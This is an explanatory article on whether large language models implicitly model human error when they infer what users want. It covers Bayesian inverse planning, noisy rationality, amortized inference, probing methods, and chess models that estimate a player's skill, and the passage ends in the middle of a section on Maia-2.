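# Do Large Language Models Implicitly Model Human Irrationality When Inferring Intent?

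## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Intent inference is the task of working out what a person wants to achieve from what they say or do. People do this constantly, and software that takes requests in ordinary language must do it too. The task is difficult because people don't always ask for what they want or choose what suits them best. They misspeak, misjudge, rely on outdated facts and give in to temptation. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a huge written record of people making these errors. Whether they also learn to allow for such errors, without anyone programming them to, matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

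Even in ordinary questions, what people ask for can differ from what they want. Programmers call it an "XY problem" when somebody needs help with X but asks only about Y, their chosen way of doing it. In *XYBench*, Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks how to parse XML, a format for structured data, with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. An expert infers that the user wants to get data out of a file and suggests an XML parser, because regular expressions break on nested material. Among the real questions they collected from the help sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange, the most common fault was fixation on a wrong approach (43 to 59%), followed by a missing concept (25 to 32%) and a false belief about how something works (10 to 16%). They picked these questions because someone in the thread had mentioned an XY problem, so the percentages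 describe the mix of faults in these questions, not how often users make them.

Actions are no easier to interpret. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. Her path fits several explanations. She may have changed her mind, or posted a letter and hurried on to her next errand, or she may just be moving erratically towards the place she was heading for all along.

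### From behaviour back to goals

Bayes' rule, the basic law for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the problem an exact form:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, one calculates the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The prior, P(goal), is the probability of the goal before anyone saw the behaviour. The likelihood, P(behaviour | goal), is the probability that a person with that goal would behave in this way. Calculating a likelihood is forward prediction, from goals to behaviour, and Bayes' rule uses the result for inverse inference, from behaviour to goals. Inverse inference therefore requires a rationality model, which is an assumption about how goals produce behaviour, including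 mistaken behaviour.

Readers seem to apply a model of human error to grammar without noticing. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, showed people sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed" and asked them to restore what the writer meant. The writer either meant one gift and got the verb wrong, or meant several gifts and dropped an *s*. The prior slightly favours several gifts, since there are several kids, but the likelihood favours one gift, because speakers get the verb wrong more often than the noun. Across two studies, with 99 and 120 participants, a model that combined the two matched people's corrections better than a model that used only one. The error rates implied by people's corrections also came close to those measured in speech production experiments, even though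 a rule of "assume the smallest slip" would favour the missing *s*. However, people put much more weight on the prior than Bayes' rule prescribes, unless the ratings that Qian and Levy used to estimate it were too flat.

### The noisy-rational choice rule

Grammar slips come with statistics. For choices in general, researchers mostly rely on a single formula. Give each option *c* a utility *U(c)*, a number for how well it serves the person's goals. The probability that the person picks *c* is then

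$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, U(c'))}$$

or, for short, proportional to exp(β*U*). This is noisy rationality, which the technical literature often calls Boltzmann rationality after the physicist's distribution of the same shape. Better options are likelier, near-ties come out almost at random, and expensive blunders are rare. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows without limit, the person always takes the best one. Take two options, one of them better by a single unit of utility: the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1, 95% at β = 3 and more than 99% at β = 5.

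β also fixes how much an observer may conclude from a choice. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee, and the observer is weighing "tea is better for her by one unit" against "coffee is better for her by one unit". At β = 1 her choice multiplies the odds in favour of tea by 2.7; at β = 5, by 148. An observer who sets β too high therefore treats a single slip as near-proof of the wrong goal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports just this asymmetry: overestimating β is particularly harmful to inferring what people want.

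The formula also covers requests. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat an utterance as a choice among all the things the speaker could have said. A sentence such as "Do not go over the water" has no utility of its own, so they give it the average utility of the routes a robot might take in obeying it. The observer never sees the list of alternatives and may guess it wrongly. They justify the formula as the one that assumes the least when all we know about a person is that her choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. A larger shortfall means a lower β.

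### Noise, bias, false belief and lack of skill

β does not capture the direction of people's errors. The formula treats errors as random scatter around the best option, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people often depart from the best choice in systematic ways. The general term "irrationality" covers any departure, random or systematic, of a person's choices or words from what would best serve their own goals given their beliefs.

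The formula was made for random noise, such as when someone stacking blocks drops one in the wrong place or someone typing hits the key next to the one they meant. The next attempt will probably go right, and such slips average out over many observations.

Systematic bias does not average out with more data, which can instead strengthen a wrong conclusion. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Under the tea-and-coffee calculation with β = 1, each cigarette multiplies the odds that she prefers smoking by 2.7, so after ten cigarettes the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

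Evans and his co-authors modelled one such bias, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. A person who discounts like this takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. The same person prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, but switches to the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day arrives. They simulated a diner who ends up at a donut shop on two evenings out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third. A model without the bias infers that the diner prefers donuts. A model that allows for it gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café but cannot resist the donuts when passing them, which is barely better than even and seems about right for three evenings' evidence. People reason similarly. When participants were shown a diner with a history of choosing the café who went into the donut shop, they rated temptation the most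 plausible explanation. People do not always make such allowances, and Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, cite evidence that people generally assume others to be rational.

A person can reason faultlessly from a false belief. Suppose a diner walks across town to a noodle shop, not knowing that it has closed. She is not irrational by the definition above, but an observer who assumes she knows about the closure will misread where she was going. Requests can rest on false beliefs too. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" when the folder holds one item. Unlike with a bias, the assistant can often find the error by checking the facts.

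A person who lacks skill knows the relevant facts and wants the right thing but cannot work out how to get it. For example, people lock themselves out of the house because they did not think ahead to the keys. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of failure with a maze puzzle. A character wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one sequence, the character spends a key on the first door towards the red gem, leaves the other keys behind and gets stuck at the second door. Human observers named the red gem as soon as the first door opened. The noisy-rational model shifted towards the yellow gem as the likely goal, because yellow was the only gem still within reach and the model did not allow for bad planning. A model that assumed limited planning matched people's judgements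 closely (a correlation of 0.87), though the experiment had only 18 usable participants, and the noisy-rational model did slightly better where the character merely took a false step.

One act can fit several of these descriptions, so an observer has to use context to choose between them. Alanqary and colleagues point out that someone who turns back for their keys one step outside the door has probably made a slip, while someone who turns back at the bus stop has probably failed to plan.

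Assuming the wrong kind of error can lead to bad inferences about what people want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, because there is no certified record of real people's goals to check inferences against. Treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. But when the bias was modelled correctly, most kinds of biased person revealed more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. In their example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether he likes high or low speed, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if he likes high speed, so his behaviour reveals his preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports a more favourable result for the simple formula, which can approximate many systematic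 biases once β is estimated from the data. The two results are compatible, since estimating β works better than setting it too high, and knowing the actual bias can work better still.

One way to check a model of human behaviour is to test whether it can predict what people do when their goal is known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that a model that fails this test cannot infer the goal when it is unknown. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot show which parts of it are mistakes.

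### One contradictory request, worked through

In conversation, the evidence of what someone wants is often a single sentence, which may contradict itself. *ReIn* (2026), on how conversational agents recover from errors, lists inconsistency within an utterance as one way user requests go wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant to sort a table "by date, descending, so the oldest is on top". Descending order puts the newest date on top, so the technical term contradicts the plain phrase that follows it.

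The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Before the message arrives, the two goals are equally likely. Users fall into two behaviour types, or recurring ways of acting or erring. Careful users, 70% of the total, misuse "descending" 1% of the time, while confused users, the other 30%, misuse it half the time. Both types misstate the plain phrase 2% of the time. Goal, type and the two possible slips are otherwise independent, so each row of the table is a product of probabilities.

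| Goal | User | Prior | Says "descending" | Says "oldest on top" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest on top | Careful | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00343 | 4% |
| Oldest on top | Confused | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.07350 | 86% |
| Newest on top | Careful | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00693 | 8% |
| Newest on top | Confused | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00150 | 2% |

Adding the two rows for each goal gives a probability of about 90% for "oldest on top". Adding the two rows for confused users gives about 88%, up from 30% before the message. The same calculation therefore estimates both what the user wants and what sort of user is asking. A confused user chooses "descending" at random, so the word gives no information about the order they want, and the inference depends on the plain phrase.

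If the assistant instead assumes that every user is careful, the contradiction must come from a slip on either the technical word (a 1% chance) or the plain phrase (a 2% chance), so the plain phrase is more likely to be the mistake. The probability that the user wants the oldest on top falls to 33%, and the assistant sorts the table the wrong way round.

The two types are not strictly necessary for this one message, since an observer who treats all users alike, with an average misuse rate of 15.7%, also arrives at 90%. They matter for the next request. Suppose the same user now writes only "sort the prices, descending", and both orders are again equally likely beforehand. If a stranger wrote this, the probability that they meant highest price first would be 84%. For this user, who has just shown signs of confusion, it is 56%, and the assistant would do well to ask. An observer who uses only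 the average misuse rate stays at 84%, because the first message did not change their estimate of how likely this user is to misuse the word.

### How language models learn

Users don't give a language model such a table, so what it does with the request comes from its training, which has two main stages.

In pretraining, the model receives passages from a huge body of text (web pages, books, forum threads, code) and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The text contains plenty of typos, bad advice and confused questions, often followed a few lines later by a correction.

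Developers turn the resulting text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which trains it further on sample conversations, tasks that a program can mark, and human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model called the reward model learns to score answers to fit those comparisons, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. This step assumes a model of human rationality, the noisy-rational rule. For two options, the rule gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as logistic(β × (score of A − score of B)), where the logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

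In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe that developers typically hold β constant, as if every judgement were equally reliable. The researchers instead lower β when another language model flags a judgement as possibly biased. In tests on simulated feedback where three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, assistants trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often.

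A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt to its prompt, the text it receives as input. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a user mixes up the meaning of "descending" once, an assistant may learn in context to be less certain what the user means when the word next appears without clarification.

Researchers can also look inside a model for information about a user. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from them. For instance, researchers could record activations while a model processes messages from careful and confused writers, then train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new messages, the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the model uses that information to choose an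 answer requires a further experiment, such as altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

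## What it would mean for a language model to model human error implicitly

If a language model allows for human error, it does so through weights it acquired while learning to predict text. Nobody programs it to list a user's possible goals and multiply probabilities, as in the sorting example. Statisticians deliberately build similar networks, using a method called amortized inference, and their work gives "implicitly" a fairly exact meaning.

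### Amortized inference

The sorting example needed only four products, one for each combination of goal and type, but exact Bayesian computation becomes unmanageable with realistic numbers of goals, beliefs and habits. It also starts afresh with every case. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such methods "memoryless" because answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones.

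Amortized inference does the expensive work in advance. Write *z* for what is hidden (the person's goal and type) and *y* for what the observer sees. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a *z* from the prior, simulate the behaviour *y* of such a person, and repeat this many times.
2. Train a network *q* to take *y* as input and output a probability for each possible *z*. The penalty is −log *q*(*z* | *y*), which is large when the network gave the true *z* a low probability.
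3. Feed the trained network a new *y* and read off its answer in one pass.

The term "amortized" comes from accounting. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) explains that the computation used in training is spread over many later uses, each of them several orders of magnitude faster than conventional methods. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025), a program that generates cases is enough, so no one has to write down a formula for the likelihood.

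The network approaches the Bayesian answer because of the penalty. For a given *y*, its average is

$$-\sum_z p(z \mid y)\log q(z \mid y) = -\sum_z p(z \mid y)\log p(z \mid y) + \sum_z p(z \mid y)\log\frac{p(z \mid y)}{q(z \mid y)}$$

The network can't affect the first term on the right. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals the true posterior *p*(*z* | *y*). In the sorting example, a million simulated requests would include about 85,000 with the contradictory wording, and about 77,000 of those would come from people who want the oldest on top. The network therefore does best by assigning that intent a probability of 90%, even though its training data doesn't include the table of error rates.

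Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn to approximate Bayesian inference. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) reports close approximations to exact Bayesian predictions in a single pass. *Universal priors* (2026) finds that a pretrained transformer comes very close to the exact answer in cases simple enough to calculate. The approximation is only as good as the training cases, however, so a network trained only on careful users would misread confused ones. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) stresses that such a network approximates the Bayes rule of the simulator that generated its training data, which may not suit other data.

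### Learning what kind of agent is acting

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) moved from statistics to modelling other minds. Earlier systems for inferring goals relied on a hand-written model of rationality, usually noisy rationality. The DeepMind team instead trained a network, ToMnet, to learn from examples how agents behave. The examples showed simulated agents moving around small grid mazes containing coloured objects. ToMnet condensed each agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers (the "character embedding") and used this to predict what the agent would do in a new maze. The network's weights, which are shared across agents, act as a prior about agents in general, while the embedding acts as a posterior about the particular agent being observed.

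When agents moved at random according to fixed personal habits, the network's predictions closely matched the Bayes-optimal ones. The network also adjusted its inferences to the type of agent when some agents were highly predictable and others highly erratic.

Other experiments are closer to inferring intent. In one, a fifth of the agents were penalized so heavily for moving that they generally took the closest object. If an agent had crossed the maze for an orange object, the ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere. If it had taken the green object next to it, the ToMnet mostly predicted that it would again take something nearby. Taking an object thus counted as strong evidence of a preference only when the agent had gone out of its way. In another experiment, some agents were blind, so their movements revealed nothing about which object they preferred, and the embedding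 fell back on the prior for these agents. A language model should likewise fall back on its prior when a confused user says "descending."

The ToMnet also accounted for false beliefs. When an object moved without the agent seeing it, the network predicted that the agent would head for the old location, although the network's input showed the whole maze. It made this prediction even when its training had included no such moves, but it treated the edge of the agent's field of view as less sharp than it was.

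The agents were programs in a toy world, and the training data was sorted by agent, unlike most web text. Rabinowitz and colleagues also point out that the network need not infer an agent's rewards to predict its actions. In their simple mazes, the agents' preferences happened to be easy to read from the embedding. A model that predicts human behaviour well might represent people's goals in a form that is harder to read, or might not represent them at all.

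### From next-word prediction to models of writers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the corresponding argument for text. He claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence what the models write.

Andreas's simplest demonstration uses an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without bylines, and trained a small network to predict them. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. That is the best possible accuracy if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, because one in sixteen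 O-type articles will have used only one set by then. He then set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, and 89% of what it generated was A-type.

The same paper collects evidence from models of real text. A network trained on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without star ratings, developed a single unit that predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at an extreme value controlled the tone of what the network wrote. An early language model answered 38% of a set of trick questions truthfully. This rose to 58% after an introduction that presented the answers as a careful professor's, and fell below 20% after a string of conspiracy theories. Andreas calls such results narrow slices of what a full model of a writer would contain. The systems he surveyed are far weaker than current ones.

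Extended to human error, the argument runs as follows:

1. Text comes from people who differ in their goals, their skill and the errors they make.
2. Knowing these things about a writer helps to predict the next word.
3. Training rewards prediction, so the network comes to encode them.
4. The network uses this encoding when, as a finished assistant, it answers a request.

**Do people's errors remain in the text?** Authors, editors and spell-checkers remove many errors before publication. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) offers weak evidence that this matters. Yeltekin and Bauer asked 13 models what short Python programs would print, with instructions to answer like a student who has a particular misconception. The general-purpose model Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) gave the student's wrong answer 86.7% of the time. The coding version, Qwen3-coder,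 did so 45.0% of the time and otherwise mostly gave the correct answer, which Yeltekin and Bauer attribute to training on large amounts of correct code. Results for the other two pairs of general-purpose and coding models were mixed, with the coding model slightly behind in one (55% against 62%) and ahead in the other (53% against 38%).

Even unedited text teaches a model little about intent if it contains a mistake that nobody noticed, because the text doesn't show what the writer was trying to do. If the writer fixed the mistake before posting, the text shows the goal but not the error. The useful passages contain both, such as a confused question on a help forum followed by a reply that identifies the real problem. Nobody knows how much of the training data looks like this.

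Knowing about the writer seems to help a model if the knowledge comes from the person's own words. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) reports that a model with eight billion parameters did better on a range of language tasks when its training included earlier writing by the same author. Descriptions of a person help much less. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict individual responses in transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Adding details such as the participant's age, nationality, education and diagnoses made practically no difference (effect sizes between −0.02 and 0.02). The transcripts already contained the person's earlier responses, which may have left little for a description to add. The result also may not apply to behaviour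 types, which describe how people act rather than which demographic group they belong to.

**Must the network encode any of this?** Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the link between prediction and inference in a formula. With a sum in place of their integral, it reads

$$p(\text{next words} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_z p(\text{next words} \mid \text{context}, z)\; p(z \mid \text{context})$$

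where *z* is the writer's state, including beliefs and goals. The last factor is a posterior over writers. A network that predicts perfectly therefore gives the same answer as one that first infers who is writing, but the formula leaves open how it gets there. Unlike the statisticians' networks, a language model never learns the true *z* for its training examples.

A system can pick up patterns in a writer's text without simulating the writer. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple statistical classifier that used only word choice identified with 92% accuracy which of five language models had written a text. It also identified which of 43 assigned personalities the model was playing 32.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The classifier does not represent goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) therefore go too far in *The Persona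 Selection Model* when they write that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals. Simulation would improve the predictions, but real networks predict imperfectly and may use simpler methods. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) more cautiously calls it a hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate the personas in their data.

A network that identifies novices by a superficial cue such as vocabulary may still model human error, since experts also recognise novices this way. But to model error, it must predict a novice's mistakes as well as a novice's wording.

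The evidence is mixed on whether the encoding survives post-training. Post-trained models predicted human responses worse than their pretrained counterparts in almost every comparison that Binz and colleagues made, and in the Qwen family the effect size grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found the same for games played over many rounds, such as bargaining, where the pretrained model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models usually predicted better in one-off games and choices between lotteries, where people stay closer to the textbook answer.

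However, these studies measure how well a model predicts what a person will do, whereas an assistant has to reply to that person. An assistant may get worse at continuing a confused user's message and still detect the confusion. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that a pretrained model's internal features mostly keep their meaning through post-training, though longer and more intensive post-training could make models less like the people in their data, a concern raised in the announcement of Anthropic's *persona selection model*. Post-training might even strengthen the relevant ability, since people who compare answers presumably prefer the one that solves their actual problem.

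### Five abilities that are easy to confuse

A student learning Python writes the condition `len(lst) > 0 and lst[0] == 1`. She believes that Python always checks both halves of an "and", so she expects the program to crash when the list is empty. In fact, Python stops as soon as the first half is false, so the code is safe. Her mistake is a false belief, but the same distinctions apply to slips and biases.

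| Ability | What a model with this ability does |
|---|---|
| Tolerating errors in its input | Understands the student when she types "emtpy list" |
| Being irrational or mistaken itself | Also concludes that the code will crash |
| Imitating people who err | Answers "it crashes" when told to play a student with this misconception |
| Predicting people's errors | Foresees, from her earlier homework, that she will answer "it crashes" in a quiz |
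| Seeing through errors to the goal | When she asks for two nested checks "so it won't crash", realises that she wants code that is safe for empty lists, and tells her she already has it |

Only seeing through errors to the goal is the claim at issue. The other abilities can come and go without it.

A model can tolerate typos without representing the writer at all, for instance, because it can learn that "emtpy" is another spelling of "empty". Tolerance of typos also doesn't track general competence very well. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests into categories, and the model that scored highest on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as a closely related model. Larger models do somewhat better. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical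 Errors* (2025), typos reduced the performance of the small Gemma models by 9.9% and that of the large ones by 3.7%.

A model's own rationality is separate from its ability to model human error. Binz and colleagues cite earlier findings that human-like biases tend to disappear in newer, more heavily post-trained models. Those models may or may not recognise the biases in others, just as a teacher who no longer makes a beginner's mistake may or may not spot it in a pupil.

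Language models can imitate an error very well when the prompt describes it. Claude Opus 5 gave the misconceived answer to 96.7% of Yeltekin and Bauer's questions. But a model that can imitate an error may also make it in the wrong places. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to simulate a student with one misconception applied it to problems where it wasn't relevant.

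Predicting errors is also different from making them. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that played games exactly as theory prescribes would predict real players badly. Inferring intent from behavior relies partly on predicting behavior, but a model that predicts errors well might still take a mistaken request at face value.

Diagnosis, in which a model is given a wrong answer and must name the misconception behind it, is the task in these experiments closest to inferring what someone wants despite their errors. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) treats diagnosis as a separate task from simulating wrong answers, and Yeltekin and Bauer's results support the separation. Qwen3-coder was 42 percentage points behind its general-purpose counterpart at imitating students but only 8 points behind at describing their misconceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at diagnosis,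 described the right misconception 92% of the time. Diagnosis is easier than intent inference, though, because a student taking a quiz obviously wants the right answer. With a request, the goal is also unknown, so the model has to estimate the goal and the error together.

### Three tests

Evidence for the claim can come from a model's behaviour, from its internal representations, and from experiments on whether it uses those representations.

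A behavioural test keeps the request fixed and varies what the model has seen of the person making it. The researcher must know the person's true goal, either by constructing the case or by asking them. If the user has already mixed up a technical term, the model should give that term less weight next time, roughly in line with Bayes' rule. A model that answers careful and confused users alike is evidence against implicit modelling of error. So is one that responds to every kind of error in the same way, for example by discounting a technical term as much after a spelling mistake as after a misuse of the term. Interpreting a single muddled message correctly is weak evidence, because an observer who knows only the average error rate can do that too.

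To test for internal representation, researchers train a probe to read the person's behaviour type and goal from the model's activations, then try it on new people and new topics. If the probe does no better than a classifier that only counts words, the case for internal representation is weaker. A successful probe also needs a control, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can score highly by exploiting noise. A failed probe is weaker evidence against internal representation than it may seem. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images and found places where probes could read little about the count, yet altering the activations changed it. In other parts of the same networks, probes read the count easily but altering the activations had no effect.

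To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers therefore have to change it and check whether the output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a probe can be. They used a probe that classifies a model's activations as "true" or "false", split the activations into thousands of separate features, and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

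For intent inference, the equivalent experiment would alter the activations so that the model represents a careful user as a confused one, without changing the text of the request. If the model uses this representation to infer what the user wants, it should now interpret the same words differently. If the answer stays the same, or changes no more than it does after a random alteration of equal size, that is evidence against the claim. A change of tone would not be enough to support it. An assistant that switches to simpler words for the Python student but still writes the nested checks she asked for has adapted to a novice without accounting for her mistake.

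## Chess models that estimate a player's skill

Chess is an unusually clean way to test whether a network estimates a person's behaviour type, because researchers can measure both the type and the mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) point out in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that online players have left a record of more than a billion games, that every player has a rating, and that researchers can score each move with programs that play far better than any human.

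A player's rating under Elo, or a system derived from it, rises after a win, and rises more if the opponent was strong. According to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time. Lichess, a free chess site, supplied the games for most of the studies below. Its average rating in 2020 was 1525, and a tenth of its players were rated above 2000. Researchers score a move by using a chess engine such as Stockfish to estimate the player's chance of winning before and after it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least ten percentage points.

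### Skill as a measurable behaviour type

Skill in chess is close to the β of noisy rationality. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, took an engine's scores as the utilities of the available moves and gave each move a weight

$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

where δ is how much worse the move is than the best one. The parameter *s* ("sensitivity") sets how well a player tells good moves from slightly inferior ones, with lower values for finer discrimination, and *c* ("consistency") sets how reliably the player avoids the inferior ones. If *c* were 1 and each move's probability were proportional to its weight, this would be the noisy-rational rule with β = 1/*s*. Regan and Haworth got a better fit with *c* near 0.5 and a more complicated conversion from weights to probabilities. They fitted the model to tournament games by players rated from 1600 to 2700 and found that the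 parameters changed smoothly with Elo.

But knowing how reliable a player is doesn't tell us which mistakes they will make. The usual way to make a weak computer opponent is to limit how many moves ahead the engine looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this reproduces the moves of weak humans and found that it doesn't. Limited versions of Stockfish matched human moves 33 to 41% of the time, and the strongest version was generally the best at predicting even fairly weak players.

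Maia is a set of nine networks trained to predict the next human move, each on 12 million games from a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. The networks matched human moves 46 to 53% of the time, and each did best on players rated close to those in its training games. Weak players' moves therefore have patterns that a network can learn. But the networks for the lowest and highest bands predicted the same move in 65% of positions, so a single move often reveals little about the player's skill.

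### Estimating skill from the moves alone

The developers of Maia sorted the games by rating. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to estimate skill without being given ratings. Karvonen trained two small models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million Lichess games written as lists of moves ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and so on). The models were trained only to predict the next character and received no rules or picture of the board. The larger model still made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which plays at a rating of about 1300.

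Knowing the players' skill helps with this task, since a strong player will usually take an undefended queen and a weak one may overlook it. To see whether the models encoded skill, Karvonen trained probes on activations from turns 25 to 35 of each game to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller one.

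The same probes scored 69.3% and 70.2% on networks of the same sizes with random weights. An untrained network still passes along some information about the moves it receives, which a probe can use, so only the remaining difference of about 20 percentage points is evidence of something the models learned. The task was also fairly easy, because it left out players rated between 1550 and 2050, who make up most of the dataset. When Karvonen trained probes to estimate the exact rating, they were off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a random network.

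Still, Karvonen's trained models could separate the two extremes of skill from part of a single game. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes an earlier purpose-built system that needed 26 chess games to predict players' ranks with over 80% accuracy. That system had the harder task of telling many ranks apart, but it had learned from games labelled by rank, whereas Karvonen's models had no labels.

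Karvonen also altered the models' representation of skill. He averaged a model's activations over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted their average over 2,000 low-skill games. Adding the difference to the model's activations should make it continue a game as if the players were better, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He had each version play 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level, some from the normal starting position and some from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

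| Model and starting position | Unaltered | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller model, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger model, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller model, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The gains are better evidence than the losses, because almost any damage to a network will make it play worse, though Karvonen did check that the altered models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The gains were small in games that started normally. Karvonen suggests that the average player in the training games, rated 1690, was already better than the models, so the models had little unused ability.

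After 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate rose by a factor of 2.6, probably because random moves resemble those of terrible players, so the model predicts more terrible moves. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill, which fits this explanation. The unaltered model was capable of much better chess in these positions, but its low estimate of the players' skill seems to have made it play worse.

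That estimate was also wrong, in a sense, because no weak player had made those moves. A language model that learns to estimate skill from text can misjudge it when the text is unlike anything in its training data. An assistant with the same flaw might treat an unusual but sensible request as muddled.

Karvonen's models pass two of the three tests for implicitly modelling a player's skill. They encode it, and changing the encoding changes the moves they predict. But predicting the next move is like continuing a confused user's message rather than answering it.

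### How Maia-2 simulates weak players

To help a person who is making a mistake, an observer needs to represent both the mistake and the better option. A network that simulates beginners might represent only the mistake. Researchers can check this directly with Maia-2, the network that Tang and colleagues built to replace the nine Maias, because they can change the rating it receives while keeping the board and the network's weights fixed. Maia-2 takes the current board and both players' ratings, grouped into 11 bands, and predicts the human move correctly about 53% of the time. No model could get close to 100%, since even the same person doesn't always play the same move in the same position.

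Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at some higher rating. They considered whether, at low ratings, the network fails to encode the relevant facts about the position, or encodes them but gives them less influence over the move.

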